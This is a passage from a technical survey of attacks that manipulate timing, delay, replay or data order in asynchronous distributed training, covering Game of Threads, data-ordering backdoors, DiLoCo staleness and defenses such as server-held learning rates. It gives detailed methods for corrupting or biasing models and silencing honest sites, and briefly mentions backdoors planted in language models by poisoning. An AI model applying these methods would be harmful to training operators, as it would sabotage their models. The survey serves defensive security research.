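The proof compares the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient as soon as a worker starts computing it. The two differ only by the undelivered gradients, at most one for each of the other workers. With K workers, step size γ and no gradient larger than G, the models are at most (K − 1)γG apart, however long the delays are. This bound does not cover replays, because the real model then receives an extra copy of a gradient that the imaginary one never gets.

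Other methods throw away gradients that are no longer useful. Cohen, Daniely and colleagues (2021), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays*, propose Picky SGD, which applies a gradient only if the model is still close to the point where the worker computed it. In the attack with one held gradient, the model had moved from 1 almost to 0, so the server would have discarded the old gradient with any tolerance below that distance. The guarantee depends on the average delay, but it is only that, with probability at least one half, the run passes through a good model at some point.

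Attia and colleagues have the server collect a batch of gradients computed on the current model and ignore older ones. Their bound can be based on the median delay or any other quantile, so an attacker who makes a tenth of the gradients extremely late has little effect on it. In a simulation with 640 workers and random delays, a practical version that accepts slightly old gradients classified 87.4% of test images correctly, compared with 86.2% for ordinary asynchronous SGD. With 40 workers, the two methods were nearly equally accurate.

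Training may not need late gradients at all. *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026) argues that synchronous methods are close to optimal when computing times vary at random. If so, some operators could avoid these attacks by training synchronously, with little loss of speed. This may not hold under attack, however, because an attacker's delays are not random.

### When the attacker chooses delays during the run

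Several of these guarantees allow delays of any length, and some let an adversary choose them. But Cohen et al. and Attia et al. assume that the adversary fixes the whole schedule in advance, so that the delays are independent of the random noise in the gradients. Mishchenko et al. make a similar assumption when the step size depends on the delay. They point out that this assumption can fail even without an attacker, for example when longer inputs take longer to process.

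If the server gives late gradients less weight, an attacker who can tell gradients apart can bias training without forging any. Suppose the gradient is x − u, where u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so training should settle around x = 0. The server halves the step for sufficiently late gradients, and the attacker delays only those with u = +1. These count half as much as the others, so the model settles around −1/3. If the server drops late gradients instead, the model settles around −1.

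An on-path attacker can usually see which worker sent a gradient, even when the gradient is encrypted. If workers hold different data, that may be enough to harm training by delaying selected workers' gradients. Koloskova and colleagues warn that giving late gradients less weight in this setting favors fast workers and makes training converge to the wrong objective. The version of the Mishchenko guarantee that covers workers with different data has an error term that does not shrink with more training.

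A constant step size avoids unequal weights, but the operator has to choose it without knowing how long the attacker's delays will be. The constant-step bounds in the table require a step small enough for the longest delay. Mishchenko and colleagues avoid that requirement for convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) if the gradients are bounded. Their count of missing gradients also assumes that workers wait for their messages to get through. If the software lets a worker abandon a lost gradient and start another, an attacker can remove any number of gradients.

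Alistarh and colleagues analyzed a stronger scheduler, which sees each worker's random choices before deciding which worker goes next. Even so, they prove that the slowdown grows only with √(longest delay × number of workers) if the step size is small enough. Their attack is consistent with this bound because it needs a delay too long for the step size in use. The proof covers only strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, so it does not apply to neural networks.

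The full algorithm also divides training into epochs, here stages with a fixed number of updates, and halves the learning rate after each one. The server may apply a gradient only in the epoch in which the worker computed it. Without that rule, a gradient computed in an early epoch and held back could push a nearly finished model away from the solution.

Recent work has relaxed the assumptions about delay further:

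- *A Distributed Asynchronous Generalized Momentum Algorithm Without Delay Bounds* (2025) presents a method that converges under arbitrarily long delays, without the operator having to know a limit. Its progress depends on how many computations and messages the machines complete, so an attacker can still slow it down.
- *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization* (2026) covers training in which a few gradients are extremely large. Its basic method, which caps the size of gradients, tolerates only limited delays. In the mildest case the limit grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for a million steps if constants are ignored. A version that adjusts for staleness needs no assumptions about delays.
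- *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* (2026) addresses delays that depend on the data, the case that most earlier proofs exclude.

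## Can timing alone change what a model learns?

Timing alone can change what a model learns. Researchers have ruined a trained image classifier, and pushed it towards a label they chose, using updates that honest workers could have produced if an attacker controlled when each one ran. An attacker on a network link has less control over the workers and knows less about what they are computing, so only part of this result applies there.

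### An attacker who controls only the schedule

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest demonstration that timing alone can change what a model learns. It considers a customer who rents machines from a cloud provider they don't trust, and so trains inside a secure enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The customer can check that the enclave started with the right code and data, and the provider can't directly alter the model while it trains. But the operating system still decides when each thread runs, and Intel's SGX, the enclave technology in the study, doesn't protect against malicious scheduling.

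The training program uses Hogwild!, a form of asynchronous SGD in which several threads on one machine update shared parameters without waiting for each other. Each thread is a worker, and pausing one delays its update.

Alistarh and colleagues had proved that a hostile scheduler can slow training. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues wanted to damage the finished model instead. They attacked ResNet-18, an image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images divided equally among ten labels. Before the attacks, the model classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 after 150 epochs and to 0.001 after 250. The attacks came at epoch 350.

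### An outdated learning rate

Training runs often begin with a high learning rate and lower it as the model improves. In the program under attack, each worker keeps its own learning rate and counts its own epochs. The attacker pauses one worker early in the run, while its learning rate is still 0.1, and lets the others continue until theirs is 0.001. When the paused worker resumes, its learning rate is 100 times too high for the nearly finished model.

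Suppose the curvature is 100 in the previous section's one-parameter model, where x is the distance from the best value. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves in the right direction but overshoots, taking x from 1 to −9 and then to 81.

In the experiment, accuracy fell further with each oversized update. It usually took several to push accuracy below 15%, which the researchers defined as completely destroying the model, though fewer were enough for LeNet-5, a smaller network. One paused worker can send all of these updates, because it keeps its old learning rate after it resumes.

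Measuring staleness may not reveal this attack. If the attacker pauses the worker before it reads the parameters, the worker reads the latest version when it resumes and computes its gradient from that. The update then has τ = 0 because only its learning rate is out of date.

### The same attack with a skewed batch

An oversized step from an ordinary batch damages the model without favouring any particular label. To steer the model towards one label, the attacker waits until a worker draws a batch with unusually many examples of that label, then pauses that worker.

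Such batches occur by chance. On average, 10% of the images in a CIFAR-10 batch have any given label. In 200 epochs, a worker draws about 156,000 batches of 64 images, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect one or two of them to have the target label on at least 30% of their images. If the attacker accepts 28%, there should be about six.

A skewed batch produces a gradient that mostly raises the model's score for the common label. At a normal learning rate, later batches correct the error. At 100 times the normal rate, a slight skew is enough to change the model's predictions.

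The worker's next batch will probably not be skewed, so letting the worker continue would not help the attacker. Instead, the attacker pauses several workers, each with its own skewed batch, and releases them one after another near the end of training. The table shows the share of test images that the model then assigned to the target label, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, the share is about 10%.

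| Target label | One paused worker, batch of 32, 40% target images | Two paused workers, batches of 64, 30% target images | Four paused workers, batches of 128, 20% target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 23.1% | 32.9% | 11.1% |
| Label 3 | 37.3% | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| Label 7 | 36.4% | 36.6% | 17.3% |

The researchers chose these combinations because training was likely to produce the necessary batches. The attack was weakest with large batches, where chance rarely produces much skew. More skew did not always help, and the results became unpredictable when more than half of the batch carried the target label, perhaps because normal training had never included such batches.

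The attack is also easy to notice. If a model assigns 36.6% of the images to a label that is correct for only 10% of them, at least 26.6% of its answers are wrong. Anyone who tests it on labelled images will see that its accuracy has dropped from over 90% to below 74%.

The attacker must know what each batch contains. The PyTorch program shuffled its data with a fixed, public random seed, so anyone with the labels could work out every batch in advance. Even if the seed is private, an attacker who controls the operating system can watch a worker's memory accesses to learn which images it reads. If the labels are public, the attacker can then infer the skew.

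### Many stale gradients that agree

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also designed an attack that doesn't need an outdated learning rate. The attacker waits until the model has almost finished training, then makes many workers compute gradients from the same version of the parameters. The attacker then lets the workers apply their gradients one after another, much like the burst of old gradients that Attia and colleagues analyzed.

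Staleness alone barely changed a finished model's accuracy, even when the researchers applied large numbers of ordinary stale gradients. Near the best solution, gradients from different batches point in different directions and largely cancel.

The attacker avoids this by using only batches skewed towards the same label, whose gradients are more alike. If 100 gradients point the same way and the learning rate is 0.001, they move the model as far as one step at a rate of 0.1. If their directions were random and independent, they would typically move it only a tenth as far.

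The tests used between 20 and 1,000 workers. Attacks with more skewed batches needed fewer workers to ruin the model's accuracy. The model also became biased towards the target label, and the bias generally grew with the number of workers. For batches of 32, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect training to produce about 1,000 batches with at least 28% of one label, so finding skewed batches is less of an obstacle than having enough workers.

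### How far the evidence goes

None of the accuracy figures comes from a complete attack on an enclave. For the PyTorch tests, the researchers trained and saved the model, then loaded the saved copy and applied the malicious updates directly. They regard this as equivalent to pausing and releasing workers, and it let them repeat the experiment many times. They also had to add the falling learning rate to the example program.

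A separate prototype on a processor with SGX showed that the operating system could detect a skewed batch, pause the right worker and release it after the others had finished, but the prototype computed no gradients and trained no model. The software released with *Game of Threads* can run the two learning-rate attacks in full during training, with the operating system controlling the workers, but it only simulates the attack that uses many stale gradients.

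The attack also has to come at the end of training. A malicious update makes the loss jump, but further honest training brings it back down unless the model has permanently diverged. In the tests, the researchers stopped each attacking worker immediately after its last malicious update so that no later training could repair the model. An attacker who controls the operating system can stop a worker this way. An operator who keeps earlier copies of the model can still restore one.

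Further training can also remove behavior that an attacker planted by altering the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger.

### Which defenses stop it

One simple way to stop both attacks that rely on an outdated learning rate is to keep the rate on the server. Workers then send plain gradients, and the server multiplies each by the current rate, so a worker that resumes after a long pause cannot take an oversized step. Many systems already do this. Chiron, a system for training inside SGX enclaves, instead leaves the learning rate with the workers to reduce the server's load, so all three attacks apply to it. A system with several servers may also be vulnerable if each stores its own learning rate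 and the attacker can pause one while the rest continue.

The other change makes workers wait for each other at the end of every epoch, so no worker can fall several epochs behind. Neither change stops the attack with many stale gradients, which uses the current learning rate and needs only short pauses.

| Defense | Outdated learning rate, any batch | Outdated learning rate, skewed batch | Many stale gradients |
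|---|---|---|---|
| Server holds the learning rate | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Workers wait for each other after each epoch | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Worker restarts its step after missing too many updates | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Can stop it if the limit is low enough |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found problems with the other defenses they considered:

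- Restarting a worker that has missed too many updates gives it fresh parameters but leaves its old learning rate in place. Against many stale gradients it works only if the limit is lower than the number of paused workers, so the operator would have to tune it carefully.
- Byzantine-robust methods assume that only a limited number of workers misbehave. An attacker who controls the operating system can interfere with every worker.
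- Cyclades, a system that makes asynchronous training deterministic, would remove the attacker's influence. It depends on sparse data, in which each example affects only a few parameters, and so does not suit neural networks.
- Hiding memory accesses would make skewed batches harder to find. Blocking one method of observation leaves others, though, and shuffling the stored data in a way that reveals nothing would be very slow for datasets of hundreds of gigabytes.

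An attacker can lower accuracy by using an outdated learning rate with any batch, so even keeping the batches completely secret would not prevent this attack.

### Changing the order of the training data

Data order can also harm training in ordinary SGD with a single worker. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls how training data reach the model, for example through the storage system or the software that draws random samples. The attacker leaves every example and label unchanged.

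Suppose the model takes N steps with learning rate γ. If gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting point, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move, then

θ_end = θ_start − γ Σ gⱼ + γ² Σ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms

where the second sum covers every pair in which batch k came before batch j. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on the order, because each step changes the point at which the model computes its later gradients. Swapping two neighboring batches alters only one pair, and the previous section's example of two workers with different data showed how little that does. Rearranging a whole epoch can alter thousands.

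The attacker watches one epoch and trains a separate, smaller model on the same data. It then uses that model's loss to estimate which examples are hard for the real model, and orders them by difficulty, for instance from easiest to hardest. The researchers compared two versions of the attack, one that reordered whole batches and one that moved individual examples between batches. The table shows the range of test accuracy over four orderings.

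| Data | No attack | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News text | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures in the last column understate the damage to the image classifiers because they come from each run's best epoch. That was the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing. In almost all later epochs, the image models did little better than random guessing.

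Reordering whole batches is the closest of these attacks to reordering messages. In these tests, batch reordering lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by between 11 and 24 percentage points but had no clear effect on the text classifier.

A short attack can have a lasting effect. In another test on CIFAR-10, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch. Ordering the batches from low to high loss left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. The most damaging order put only one class of image in each batch, and the model had not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

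Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor without altering any data. They computed the gradient that images marked with a visual trigger would produce, then searched for unmarked training images with a similar combined gradient. After ten such batches, one model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test images that carried the trigger, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target labels. Training on images that carried the trigger raised this to over 99%. When the attacker could not see the model, the best average was 68%. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, reached 34% at most. In this attack, the attacker must choose the contents of each batch, which takes much more control than timing alone.

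### Later evidence and defenses for data ordering

Order also matters in later work, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose which 100 of the 60,000 training images came first, to make parts of a small network permanently inactive. After five epochs, the network's accuracy on handwritten digits was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% without the attack. They ran each setting only once and call the effect modest.

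In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks and measured the gap in performance between men and women. Changing the data order made this gap vary greatly between runs, while changing the initial parameters had little effect. The most recent updates affected the gap most. By choosing the data order for a single epoch, an attacker could control the gap with only a minor effect on overall accuracy. An operator who tested only overall accuracy would probably miss the change.

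Random shuffling normally makes the effects of order cancel out. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes 83–89% of the size of each epoch's total gradient to the order of the examples, even with ordinary shuffling, and finds that these contributions cancel only over many epochs. An attacker who chooses the order can prevent some of that cancellation. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) adds theoretical support, finding that in a related type of optimization, training under hostile shuffling still converges, but more slowly.

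Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness behind their data order came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that developers do this by deriving the random seed from the dataset itself. Changing a single bit of the data then produces a completely different order, so a developer can't easily adjust the data to get an order that suits them. An outside verifier can check whether saved copies of the model fit the required order. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) describes RNGGuard, a system that secures the sources of randomness in training software.

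These defenses protect the choice of data but don't control when the resulting updates arrive, so an operator could prove that every batch was chosen at random and still be vulnerable to delay attacks.

### What an attacker between sites could do

An on-path attacker can hold back a worker's messages, but cannot pause the worker halfway through a step, watch its memory or shut it down after a malicious update. These limits weaken all of the attacks above, some more than others.

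The attack that exploits an outdated learning rate is the most transferable to other systems. If workers multiply gradients by the learning rate before sending them, the attacker can hold an update from before a cut in the rate and deliver it afterwards. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old step size is already part of the message. Such an update is usually many versions late, so a server that checks the model version could reject it.

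A longer interruption could avoid that check. Suppose each worker counts its own steps to decide when to cut its learning rate, and the attacker blocks one worker's connection until the others have moved on to smaller steps. When the connection returns, the worker fetches the latest parameters and computes fresh gradients, but still scales them by the old, higher rate. These updates have little or no staleness. The attack works only if the blocked worker waits without timing out and the rest of the run continues without that worker. The server can prevent the attack by applying the learning rate itself.

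That fix works for ordinary gradients. In DiLoCo, however, an outer gradient combines hundreds of steps that the worker took at its own inner learning rate, and the server cannot undo those steps by controlling the outer learning rate.

Skewed batches are harder to exploit from the network, because encryption hides which examples a worker drew. An attacker who knew the dataset and the random seed might work out the batches by counting messages, so operators should keep the seed private. The attack with many stale gradients needs many updates computed on the same version of the model. In ordinary asynchronous SGD, each worker has only one update outstanding at a time, so a run across eight sites gives the attacker only eight updates to work with, while the experiments used at least 20.

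Results on data-ordering attacks transfer poorly to an attacker who controls only the link. Moving examples between batches did the most damage in those attacks, and this attacker can rearrange only the updates in transit. An epoch of 500 batches contains 124,750 pairs whose order could change, while eight updates in transit contain 28. As in the previous section's two-worker example, the new order affects only the gradients that workers compute next. An attacker who controls the remote storage that supplies the training data could carry out the full data-ordering attack, but that requires more than control of the link.

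The measurements closest to an on-path attack come from federated learning over wireless networks, where many devices train a shared model on their own data. *FLINT* (2026) tested an attacker who identifies the type of model from 5G radio signals and then jams selected devices. With synchronous training, the jamming stalled whole rounds but did not reduce the model's eventual accuracy. With asynchronous training, delayed updates made the model worse, and the harm continued after the jamming stopped. Test loss was on average 1.47 higher than normal after jammed updates and 0.83 higher after updates the attacker had not jammed.

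Blocking messages in the other direction can also do harm. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022), an attacker stopped one carefully chosen device from receiving the shared model, and accuracy fell to 63.1%. When the attacker chose the device at random, accuracy stayed at 95.1%. Both studies involved wireless devices rather than data centers, whose operators can often reroute traffic when a link fails.

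## What does a late or repeated update do in DiLoCo-style training?

A late or repeated update can do more damage in DiLoCo-style training than in plain asynchronous SGD, because the outer optimizer's momentum keeps applying it long after it arrives. When researchers made every update several rounds late, the standard outer optimizer diverged. Giving late updates less weight prevented the divergence, but it also lets an attacker remove most of an honest site's influence by delaying that site's messages.

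Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks a DiLoCo run by replaying or deliberately delaying outer gradients. The evidence about late or repeated updates comes from arithmetic, tests of naturally occurring delays, and attacks on related systems.

### How far a replayed update moves the model

If an attacker delivers an outer gradient g a second time, the extra copy eventually moves the parameters by εg/(1 − β), where ε is the outer learning rate and β is the momentum. Only (1 + β)εg of that movement happens on arrival. With DiLoCo's usual settings, ε = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the total is 7g. If the worker took 500 local steps to produce g, one extra delivery eventually moves the model seven times as far as those steps moved the worker's copy.

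Copies that arrive in a row reinforce each other, because each one adds to the momentum that the next step applies.

| Delivery | Movement at this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9εg | 1.9εg |
| Second | 2.7εg | 4.6εg |
| Third | 3.4εg | 8.0εg |
| Fourth | 4.1εg | 12.1εg |

Liu and colleagues derived the four-delivery total to explain a problem that occurs with honest workers. If four workers finish together with the same outer gradient, a synchronous server averages the four and moves the model by 1.9εg. An asynchronous server that applies them one after another at full weight moves it by 12.1εg. The asynchronous server moves the model by the same amount if one worker sends all four copies.

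These sums overstate the damage in a real run. Servers usually scale down each worker's contribution, so if one of eight updates in an average is a replay, it eventually moves the model by 7g/8 rather than 7g. Later honest updates also counteract the replay. In a second example with the one-parameter model, x starts at its best value of zero with no momentum left over, and each worker's local steps cover a tenth of the remaining distance. A replayed outer gradient of size 1 moves x to −1.33 at once, and momentum carries it to −1.96 three updates later. It never gets near −7 because the honest updates move x back towards zero. It reaches zero after about ten updates, then overshoots to 0.68.

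Replay works differently in Decoupled DiLoCo, where the server compares a worker's parameters with the latest shared copy. Replaying old parameters pulls the model back towards them. The pull grows as the model moves away from them and fades as it returns. An attacker could use this to undo progress, but could not use it to keep pushing the model a fixed distance in one direction, as a repeated outer gradient can.

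### Why momentum and late updates combine badly

The first detailed study of asynchronous DiLoCo found that late updates hurt training even without an attacker. Liu and colleagues took a 20-million-parameter language model with a perplexity of 61.64 and trained it further with four workers. Synchronous DiLoCo lowered the perplexity to 41.35, and asynchronous DiLoCo lowered it to 44.27. The asynchronous result was still 44.27 when all four workers were equally fast. The server applied their simultaneous updates one after another, so all but the first were slightly stale.

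Momentum was the main difficulty. Without it, asynchronous training did better than synchronous training, though the asynchronous version with Nesterov momentum still gave the best asynchronous result. Liu and colleagues tried several existing remedies:

- Multiplying each outer gradient by 1/√(1 + τ), so that older ones count less, helped only marginally.
- Discarding updates with a staleness above 10 made little difference, and neither did estimating what a stale outer gradient would have been on the current model.
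- Collecting several updates and averaging them before each step closed much of the gap but made early training unstable.

Their own solution, Delayed Nesterov, adds each outer gradient to the model straight away but updates the momentum only once every N arrivals, using the average of those N gradients. Combined with fewer local steps for slower workers, it reached a perplexity between 41.09 and 41.27.

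Delayed Nesterov also reduces the immediate effect of a burst of replays. With N = 4, four copies of g that fill one averaging period move the model by 1.9εg in that period. The ordinary rule would move it by 3.0εg, even if the server divided each copy by four. The eventual total is 10εg in both cases, so delayed Nesterov spreads the movement over more time without reducing it.

The one-parameter model shows why momentum leaves so little room for delay. Let p be the share of the remaining distance that a worker's local steps cover, so that its outer gradient is px. If every outer gradient arrives τ versions late, training is stable only when all solutions z of

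z^τ(z − 1)(z − β) + εp[(1 + β)z − β] = 0

have an absolute value below 1. The table gives the largest stable p for ε = 0.7.

| Staleness τ | No momentum | Momentum β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit up to 100% | No limit up to 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 26% | 2.2% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.1% |

Momentum makes the limit about ten times tighter at a staleness of 4. The most sensitive direction in a real model sets the limit, as in plain SGD.

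### What happened when every update was late

In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, Shah and Sun (2026) tested much longer delays. They trained language models with DiLoCo's standard outer optimizer and held every outer gradient in a queue for a fixed number of rounds. They compared the results with those of their own method, CGAD, which replaces the outer optimizer with Adam and gives late updates less weight. The table shows the final loss. A model that assigns every word fragment equal probability would score about 10.8.

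| Model and outer optimizer | τ = 0 | τ = 4 | τ = 8 | τ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters, standard | 8.0 | 85 | 171 | 488 |
| 25 million parameters, Delayed Nesterov | 5.1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 25 million parameters, CGAD | 6.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 billion parameters, standard | 9.7 | not reported | 241 | 319 |
| 1 billion parameters, CGAD | 7.5 | not reported | 9.9 | 7.4 |

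A loss in the hundreds means the model is confidently wrong, which is far worse than guessing. The standard optimizer also diverged when delays varied randomly between 0 and 16 rounds.

Further tests confirm that momentum was largely responsible. At 1 billion parameters and τ = 8, one run with the standard settings ended with a loss of 297. Removing momentum cut the loss to 19.0, which is still worse than guessing, and then lowering the outer learning rate from 0.7 to 0.1 cut it to 7.56. CGAD reached 7.20 after similar tuning. An operator could therefore get most of the protection by switching momentum off and taking smaller outer steps, without weighting updates by age. Training would progress more slowly when updates arrive on time, however, because it would lose the benefit of momentum.

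The experiments are a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do in practice. They were very short, with 200 rounds of eight local steps at 25 million parameters and 150 rounds at 1 billion. Even the successful runs ended with losses not far below what guessing would give, whereas a properly trained model of half a billion parameters reaches about 2.6. CGAD's loss at 1 billion parameters was lower at τ = 16 than at τ = 8, but the τ = 16 figure comes from a single run. Shah and Sun also tried 7 billion parameters, but the standard optimizer was unstable at that size even without delay, which they attribute to low numerical precision.

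It is also unclear how much the age weighting contributed. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent updates, so if every update is equally late and gets the same reduced weight, the reduction cancels out and CGAD should behave like ordinary Adam. Yet at 10 million parameters and τ = 16, ordinary Adam ended at 17.85 and CGAD at 7.57. Both authors work at FLock.io, a company in the field, and tested their own method, so an independent replication would be useful.

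An attacker would also struggle to create such delays in many systems. The 1-billion-parameter runs had only two workers, which kept training and sending while up to 16 rounds of earlier updates sat in the queue. If each worker had waited for new parameters before starting again, average staleness could not have exceeded one. Decoupled DiLoCo does not queue outer gradients this way, although Shah and Sun present CGAD as a replacement for its outer optimizer. They say typical delays in its production runs are much shorter than the longest they tested. The danger is greatest in systems that let workers keep sending updates without waiting for a reply.

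### Shorter delays and longer runs

In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested a much milder delay in much longer runs. In a variant called Delayed DiLoCo, workers apply each averaged outer gradient one round late so they can keep computing while the messages travel. Every model trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common budget for a full run.

| Parameters | DiLoCo | Delayed DiLoCo | LACCO |
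|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 2.961 | 3.117 | 2.988 |
| 325 million | 2.692 | 2.795 | 2.693 |
| 500 million | 2.557 | 2.675 | 2.561 |

In Delayed DiLoCo, applying updates one round late raised perplexity by 11% to 17%. Training did not diverge, but the increase is large for such a short delay. Some of it may instead come from slight differences between the workers' copies of the model.

The harm from a one-round delay depends on how long a round is. With five local steps per round, the delay raised the loss of the smallest model by only 0.006. With 75 steps, it raised the loss by 0.185. A staleness of 1 may therefore do more harm in a run with hundreds of local steps than in a run with eight. The increase in loss also grew with the number of workers, from 0.086 with two to 0.210 with 16.

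These tests delayed all workers equally. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) instead slowed some of five workers, which is closer to what an attacker on one or two links could do. The model had 15 million parameters, and each worker trained on a different language. The HeLoCo method compares each block of a returning outer gradient with the outer momentum. It keeps blocks that point roughly the same way, turns weakly aligned ones towards the momentum, and shrinks the part of any block that opposes the momentum.

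When all five workers were equally fast, HeLoCo reached an average loss of 6.50. Making one worker 15 times slower raised this to 6.66, and making four workers 15 times slower raised it to 7.64. Asynchronous DiLoCo with Nesterov momentum went from 7.03 to 7.13 and 7.81 in the same three cases. Al Asif and colleagues describe its training as unstable throughout, even though they had cut its outer learning rate to 0.07. Still, one slow worker raised the loss by less than 3% with either method.

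### Designs that avoid stale outer gradients

LACCO keeps two copies of the model to get the time savings of Delayed DiLoCo without the staleness. The workers train one copy while the outer gradient from the other is in transit, and the server never applies an outer gradient from an earlier outer iteration. At 500 million parameters, its loss was within 0.004 of ordinary DiLoCo's.

The workers still have to wait if a message takes longer than a phase of local training. In tests with four workers and a link speed of 1 Gbit/s, local training took 51.6 seconds and communication took 24.8. An attacker could delay each exchange by roughly 26 seconds without slowing the run, but any further delay would hold up all the workers. At 0.5 Gbit/s, that margin is less than two seconds. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues leave slow and failed workers to future work.

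*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* avoids stale outer gradients in another way. Each worker trains from its own latest parameters while the system averages the previous set in the background, so the workers' parameters match only approximately. A missing message weakens that round's averaging but does not make the round fail.

An attacker who blocks enough messages can make the workers drift apart. In a simplified analysis, the limit on the average squared distance between workers is proportional to

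F = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the share of disagreement that remains after background averaging, and ρ₂ is the share that remains after a second round of averaging, for which workers stop and wait. With perfect background averaging and no second round, ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 1, so F = 2. If blocked messages raised ρ₁ to 0.9, F would be 11. As ρ₁ approaches 1, the limit disappears.

A delay attack therefore slows training in the design where workers wait for complete averages, and leaves workers with mismatched models in the design where they continue without them.

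### How delay can silence an honest site

An attacker who delays chosen updates can exploit any rule that gives late ones less weight. By default, CGAD multiplies an outer gradient of staleness τ by

w(τ) = ½ · (1 + cos(πτ/32)) · e^(−0.2τ)

and ignores it completely from τ = 32. The exponential part reflects how an update loses value with age, and the cosine part brings the weight smoothly down to zero. The table compares this rule with a faster-decaying version and with the milder square-root rule that Liu and colleagues tried.

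| Staleness τ | Square-root rule | CGAD, default | CGAD, decay rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 45% | 43% | 19% |
| 8 | 33% | 17% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 24% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 17% | 0 | 0 |

If eight sites send equal-sized updates every round and the attacker delays one site's messages by eight rounds, that site's share of the total weight falls from 12.5% to 2.4%. If the site also waits for new parameters before it trains again, it delivers one update every nine rounds, which alone would cut its influence to 11% of normal. Combined with the reduced weight, this leaves the site with about 2% of its normal influence.

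The attack works by delaying some sites and not others. If all updates are equally late, Adam cancels the common factor and no site loses influence relative to the rest.

Tuning for accuracy can make the attack easier. In the 1-billion-parameter tests at τ = 8, CGAD did best with a decay rate of 0.4, which leaves an update held for eight rounds with only 3.5% of its weight. Shah and Sun acknowledge that adversarial delays could slow training by driving most weights close to zero. Their convergence guarantee does not rule this out, because it limits a weighted average of each round's squared gradients, using these same weights. When the weights are tiny, that average can be small even if the model is still far from a good solution.

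In HeLoCo's experiments, the model got steadily worse at the language in one worker's data as Al Asif and colleagues slowed that worker, while its performance on the fast worker's language barely changed. This happened even though no rule gave older updates less weight, because the slow worker contributed less often and its updates were staler. A weighting rule would add to this effect.

Average loss can hide such a shift. When four workers were slow, or three were at least six times slower than the fastest, the model began to forget the fast worker's language while it improved on the others. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the average loss stayed fairly stable. Measuring loss separately for each data source would help an operator notice a silenced site.

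Moving data between workers reduces the harm. When Al Asif and colleagues let each worker take whichever language had received the least training so far, slow workers had much less effect on individual languages. Under attack, this would work only if the system measures how much training actually reaches the model. If it counts a batch as finished when the update arrives, a language whose updates keep only 17% of their weight will appear to be on schedule. Some sites also cannot share their data, for legal or commercial reasons.

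Ignoring late updates altogether sometimes lowers the average loss. With several very slow workers, setting their outer gradients to zero improved results for HeLoCo but worsened them for asynchronous DiLoCo with Nesterov momentum. If an attacker has delayed a site, ignoring its late updates excludes that site completely.

These weighting rules do little against a quick replay. If the attacker repeats an update one round after its first delivery, CGAD still gives the copy 82% of full weight. HeLoCo's comparison with the outer momentum would probably let the copy through too, because the first copy has just become part of that momentum. Kardam, an earlier defense that combines age weighting with a filter, has the same trade-off between limiting stale updates and keeping honest slow workers.

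### The closest measured attacks

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how old messages affect language-model training. They studied pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers. Workers pass intermediate results, called activations, forward through the layers and pass gradients back. A quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and in one attack they sent values from 100 steps earlier instead of current ones.

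The model had 600 million parameters and trained across 128 workers. Its loss was 3.82 without an attack, 7.68 when workers sent old activations, and 10.16 when they sent old gradients. The damage was so severe partly because an activation belongs to a particular batch of text. When a worker sends an old activation, the later layers learn to predict the current text from an unrelated passage. An old outer gradient has no such mismatch, so these figures do not apply to DiLoCo.

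SENTINEL's defense compares what each worker sends with a running average of recent values and bans workers that repeatedly differ too much. It kept the loss at 3.84 or below in both attacks, and caught the malicious workers after an average of 13 steps in the activation attack and 7 in the gradient attack. But on a model twice the size, only 37.5% of the workers it flagged for delayed activations were malicious.

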